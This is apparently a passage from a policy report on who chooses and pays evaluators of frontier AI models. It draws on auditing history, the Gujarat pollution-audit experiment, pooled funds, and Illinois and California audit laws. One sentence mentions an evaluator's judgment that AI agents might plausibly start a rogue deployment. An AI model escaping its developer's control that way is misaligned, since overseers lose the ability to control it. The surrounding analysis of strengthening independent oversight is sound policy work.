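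Outsiders cannot easily tell whether people obey a firewall, and the organisation that wrote its rules can usually change them. Firewalls are most useful when a donor has an interest in particular findings but is willing to bind itself in a public contract. They do less to address a funder's choice of subject or an evaluator's hope of a job.

### Arthur Andersen and the accountants

Listed companies have long chosen and paid the accountants who audit them, so financial auditing shows what happens when a profession tries to manage this conflict of interest without changing who pays.

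Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Enron collapsed, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put auditors of public companies under a new oversight body that decides who can perform audits, investigates misconduct and sets fines. The act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. A similar restriction in AI might have prevented Accenture from promoting Anthropic's products while its subsidiary tested Anthropic's safeguards.

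Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted to go further and make companies change auditors at regular intervals. Congress did not adopt this, but Britain requires it of listed companies. Rotation makes an auditor less anxious to keep a client, since it will lose the client anyway, but each new auditor has to learn the business from the beginning.

Companies still pay their auditors under all these rules. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform in force that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. The best evidence they cite on the effect of who pays comes from credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business to lose.

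### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. The High Court set up this system with several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban those that filed false reports, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

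The safeguards failed. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, and some auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). At those prices, auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly moved about half of them to new rules:

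1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
3. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

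Under the old system, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the colleges', and about 29% of the time auditors falsely reported that a factory met the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For one air pollutant, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

The new system made false reports of compliance 80% less likely, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Comparisons within the same firm gave a similar result, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced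 the harshest penalties.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a shorter report on the project, describes another experiment, which raised the number of government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers thought the extra inspections had little effect because serious penalties were still several steps away.

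### Which parts of the experiment mattered

Factories under the new rules got all the changes together, including a fee nearly 90% above the usual price, so the experiment cannot show how much central payment, or any other single change, contributed to these results. The researchers have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but that evidence does not come from the random assignment.

They also argue that the parts depended on one another. A factory could still bribe an auditor who received a generous fee from the pool, unless someone checked his readings. Checks would do little if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would attract business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

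AI companies and donors could copy central payment fairly easily, but the other parts would be harder to copy. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a procedure similar to the colleges' repeat readings. In replication testing, an outside assessor repeats a company's evaluation with the same prompts and scoring. This can expose mistakes, but the assessor needs full documentation and a nearly identical version of the model, and a model may not give the same answer twice. Repeating a test could show whether a model really failed a set of hacking tasks, but not whether METR was right that agents might plausibly start a rogue deployment, so a bonus for accuracy would make little sense for that kind of judgment.

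Random assignment also needs enough evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all doing much the same work. AI has a handful of respected evaluators with different specialities, and a lottery could assign experts on scheming to test a model's knowledge of viruses. Separate lotteries for each subject would avoid this, but some lotteries might have only one or two entrants.

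The factories probably responded because they expected the regulator to read the audits and punish the worst offenders. An equally truthful AI evaluator might not have the same effect if nobody had the power to act on its report.

### Pooled funds

Pooling funds separates an evaluator's income from the company it is testing, although companies may still provide the money. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund combined contributions from companies and philanthropies. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran it at first. But the fund was small and now seems to be closing, which shows how much a voluntary pool depends on its members' continuing support.

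Koivula and Tlaie have proposed a larger pool for evaluations, to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that companies with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare to the average audit fees of large American companies. Five such companies would provide $50 million to $250 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

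This would remove the fear of losing one important client, but not an interest that all the clients share. If every company preferred gentle evaluations, a fund that was too strict could lose all its contributors. Koivula and Tlaie also propose that the companies' own industry body start the fund and provide the first money. A compulsory levy would be safer than a voluntary contribution. The evaluator would still need each company's permission to test unreleased models, and its staff could still hope for jobs at those companies.

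Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from Germany's technical inspection associations. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed someone in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The owners had good reason to want honest inspections because their own boilers could explode. But an AI company might bear only a small part of the losses from a disaster, so Koivula and Tlaie also want laws that make developers liable for harm.

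### The Illinois audit law

Illinois, California and New York were the only states with AI safety laws when Illinois enacted its own in 2026, and only the Illinois law required independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, developers that build the most powerful models and have revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year.

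The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, prohibits a developer from hiring an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer can pay for the audit but "shall not condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results". In its report, the auditor must explain how it handles conflicts of interest and disclose any held by the people who worked on the audit. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law.

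These rules would stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares and prevent the crudest form of payment for a good result. They do not clearly cover a rival's investment in the auditor, such as Anthropic's stake in Goodfire, or developer shares held by the auditor's donors. The law requires privately held developers to give the state a list of anyone who owns 5% or more of the company. But Anthropic is now public, and Jaan Tallinn's estimated 1.15% stake would have been too small to be listed anyway.

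The developer also chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, so the auditor still has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. In this respect, the law is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. But the public sees more, because the developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify what it removes. The audit mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own safety framework, so a developer could pass by carefully following a weak framework.

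### California's registry and the White House accord

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI auditing laws on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can check whether AI models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence.

From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits that AB 1405 covers. According to the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with an auditee while taking part in the audit. They must also turn down an audit if they have an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

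The employment rule addresses a gap in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. If it had applied to METR's October report on Anthropic, the evaluator who was discussing a job with the company would have had to stop the talks or leave the project. But an evaluator can still start looking for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking such a job and barred them from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Legislators removed both restrictions. This makes it easier to recruit people with experience at AI companies, but it means the rule does little to stop evaluators from hoping for a future job with a company they audit.

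The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate that an earlier version of the registry scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

SB 813 changed considerably in the legislature. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original version would have given civil immunity for harm caused by AI models that a private body had certified. That would have made certificates very valuable to developers, and lenient certifiers more attractive. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists the final law under "independent verification organizations". An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, written before the final vote, defines these as auditors that a state agency has designated for their "demonstrated expertise". They could check either "whether the AI system or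 model complies with applicable state law" or how it performs against an advanced safety standard.

The software industry group BSA opposed the bill as premature and argued that it did not do enough to ensure that verifiers would be competent and credible. BSA's members may prefer to avoid state audits altogether, but the objection is serious, because a state's approval could make a weak verifier look trustworthy.

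The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that chose a friendly auditor or later backed out might embarrass itself but would not break the law. The accord may still help evaluators get access before the state laws take effect.

Illinois could follow the Gujarat experiment more closely by creating a registry like California's and assigning each developer an auditor from it. Developers already have to pay a fee with their yearly disclosure statements, so the state could add a charge to pay the auditors. It would then need a second team to repeat some of the auditors' work.

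### Five ways to arrange an evaluation

The table compares the main arrangements. The details vary from one contract or law to another.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-paid | The company | The company | The company | Depends on the contract; in Illinois, the company publishes a redacted report |
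| Donor-paid | Donors choose whom to fund, and the company chooses whom to admit | Donors | Donors or the company | The evaluator, within the company's confidentiality terms |
| Pooled | The fund | Several companies, perhaps with donors | The fund, or a company that refuses access | The fund's agreement with the company |
| Regulator-assigned | The regulator, perhaps by lottery | A levy or central pool | The regulator | The regulator, within the law |
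| Government-run | The government | Taxpayers | The government, and the company if access is voluntary | The government |

When donors pay for evaluations, the company pays no fee but still controls access. Pooled funding weakens the evaluator's tie to any one company or donor. Only a legal right of access stops a company from ending the work, and it could be combined with any of the five arrangements. Having a regulator assign evaluators addresses the most conflicts at once, but it is slow to set up, needs a supply of qualified evaluators and gives more power to a government that may have its own conflicts.

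Companies can still choose their own assessors for some purposes. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between assessors who add expertise that a developer lacks, those who test a model with their own methods and those who confirm the developer's claims. If a company hires virologists to help design an internal test, it should choose the people it finds most useful and can reasonably pay them. Outsiders have little reason to care how independent the virologists are unless the company later presents their work as an outside check.

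Confirmation is different because other people rely on it to decide whether to believe the company. The Forum's report calls for "independence of judgment" and sustainable funding, but it does not specify who should pay, and it leaves developers free to choose their own assessors. If evaluators and money are enough for only a few independent assignments, a regulator should probably use them for unreleased models close to a dangerous threshold, since nobody else can test those.
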